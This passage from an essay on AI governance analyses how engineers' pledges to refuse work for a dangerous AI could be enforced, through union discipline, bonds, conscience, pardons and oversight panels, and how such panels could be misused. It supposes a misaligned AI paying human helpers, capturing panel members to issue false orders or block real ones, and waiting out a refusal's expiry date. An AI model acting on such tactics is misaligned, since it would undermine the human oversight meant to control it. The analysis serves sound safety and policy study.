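Unions have long had to enforce joint refusals to work. In 1967 the US Supreme Court allowed them to fine members who crossed a picket line and to collect the fines in court. But in 1985 it confirmed that members could resign during a strike and go back to work without a fine. British law forbids unions to discipline members at all for refusing to strike. A union of engineers could thus expel a member who helped the AI, but American members could resign just before helping it. The interstate voting compact guards better against late exits by delaying withdrawals made close to an election.

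Expulsion from a professional body hurts most where people need a licence to work, as doctors do. Software engineers rarely need one. Professional bodies could still publish the names of people proven to have helped the AI, and AI companies could refuse to hire them, subject to competition rules on joint boycotts. These penalties take little effort to impose, but they need reliable evidence and a profession that still exists afterwards. They also weaken as more people defect, because helpers have little to fear from colleagues who are helping too.

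Conscience has neither problem. Suppose an engineer who helped the AI would feel guilt equivalent to losing g points, whoever won. She would refuse if p were at least (20 − g) / 15, the same condition as for a bond that she would lose immediately and with certainty. With 10 points of guilt, she refuses if the chance of a block is at least 2/3, and with 20 she refuses whatever the chance. She always knows what she did, so her guilt doesn't depend on anyone else detecting it, as any bond does.

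The pledge's value depends on whether signing adds to g. The evidence on whether people keep promises that require some sacrifice is mixed. Nearly everyone who had agreed to pay a few dollars a month for Traverse City's windmill did so, but most of the Free State Project's signers seem not to have moved house as promised.

The British television show *Golden Balls* offers evidence with more money at stake. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked and then secretly chose whether to split a jackpot or steal it. If only one stole, the one who stole took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that contestants chose to split 53 percent of the time, with jackpots averaging more than $20,000. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder found in *Malleable Lies* (2019) that contestants on the show who made vague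 or conditional statements beforehand were less likely to split than those who promised plainly.

People who mean to cheat may prefer words they can later claim were technically true. A threshold pledge is conditional, so a reluctant signer could argue over its condition. Once the threshold is met, the organiser could ask each signer to say in person, "I will not restore this AI's access." A signer who avoided saying so would give the organiser a useful warning. However, the contestants were strangers making one choice on camera, and 53 percent of 100 engineers would be eight too few to block the AI.

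### Penalties that depend on who wins

Most of these penalties depend on human institutions still working afterwards. If the AI wins, there may be no judge to jail its helpers, no trustee to keep their bonds and no profession to expel them. Each engineer discounts such a penalty by her estimate of the AI's chances of winning. If she puts them at 90 percent, she refuses to help only if the expected penalty for helping a defeated AI is at least 185 points. Such penalties are weakest in a defection cascade, when they are most needed.

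A harsh penalty can even make things worse. In case B, if the expected forfeit is 85 points when the AI is blocked, someone who has already helped it gets 20 points whether it wins or loses. With any larger penalty, she is better off if the AI wins, so she has a reason to work harder for it. Twenty years in prison would put many helpers in that position.

The law could pardon helpers who stopped and reported the AI before a fixed date. Similarly, American competition authorities do not prosecute the first member of a cartel to confess, which gives every member a reason to worry that another will confess first. The pardon would have to be less generous than the reward for refusing from the start, or engineers would take the AI's advance and then claim the pardon.

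The sanctions that would survive an AI victory, at least in part, are those that take effect before it. If an engineer breaks the pledge, her employer can revoke her access the same day, a trustee can take her bond while it still has value, and she may feel ashamed at once. Enforcement before the outcome requires quick decisions by people with considerable power, who may misuse it.

### When the enforcer is the danger

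A panel that can declare an AI misaligned, order a hundred engineers to stop work and confiscate the deposits of those who disobey would be a target for anyone who could gain from controlling it. A company could use that power to shut down a competitor's harmless system. A government could call an opponent's AI a danger and jail the people who ran it. A misaligned AI might try to control the panel and have it ban the systems people were using to detect or resist it.

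The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to have both speed and safeguards. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress. Making companies obey while they appeal makes sense if an AI could do great harm in five days, but it would also let an official acting in bad faith keep a company's AI switched off for weeks before a judge ruled.

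Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency that would monitor frontier AI at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would provide independent advice. Because the agency would have access to the most powerful systems in the country, anyone who corrupted it would gain that access too.

Requiring more votes makes a false order less likely but makes a genuine order easier to block. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of capturing each member of a five-person panel, independently of the others. If three votes can order a refusal, the AI has about a 0.9 percent chance of capturing the three members it needs to issue a false order, and the same three could block a genuine one. If an order takes four votes, the chance of a false order falls to about 0.05 percent, but the AI needs only two members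 to block a genuine order and has about an 8 percent chance of capturing them. The better rule depends on whether the engineers are more afraid of refusing needlessly or of failing to refuse when they should.

The organisers could limit the damage by dividing the work. One group would decide whether the AI had met the trigger, another would judge individual breaches, and a third would hold the bonds without knowing why anyone had signed. These groups should be able to order engineers only to refrain from the acts on the list. A refusal could also end after 30 days unless a fresh panel, drawn by lot from a larger pool, voted to renew it. A corrupt panel could then hold up the engineers for at most a month, although an AI that knew the expiry date could wait until then.
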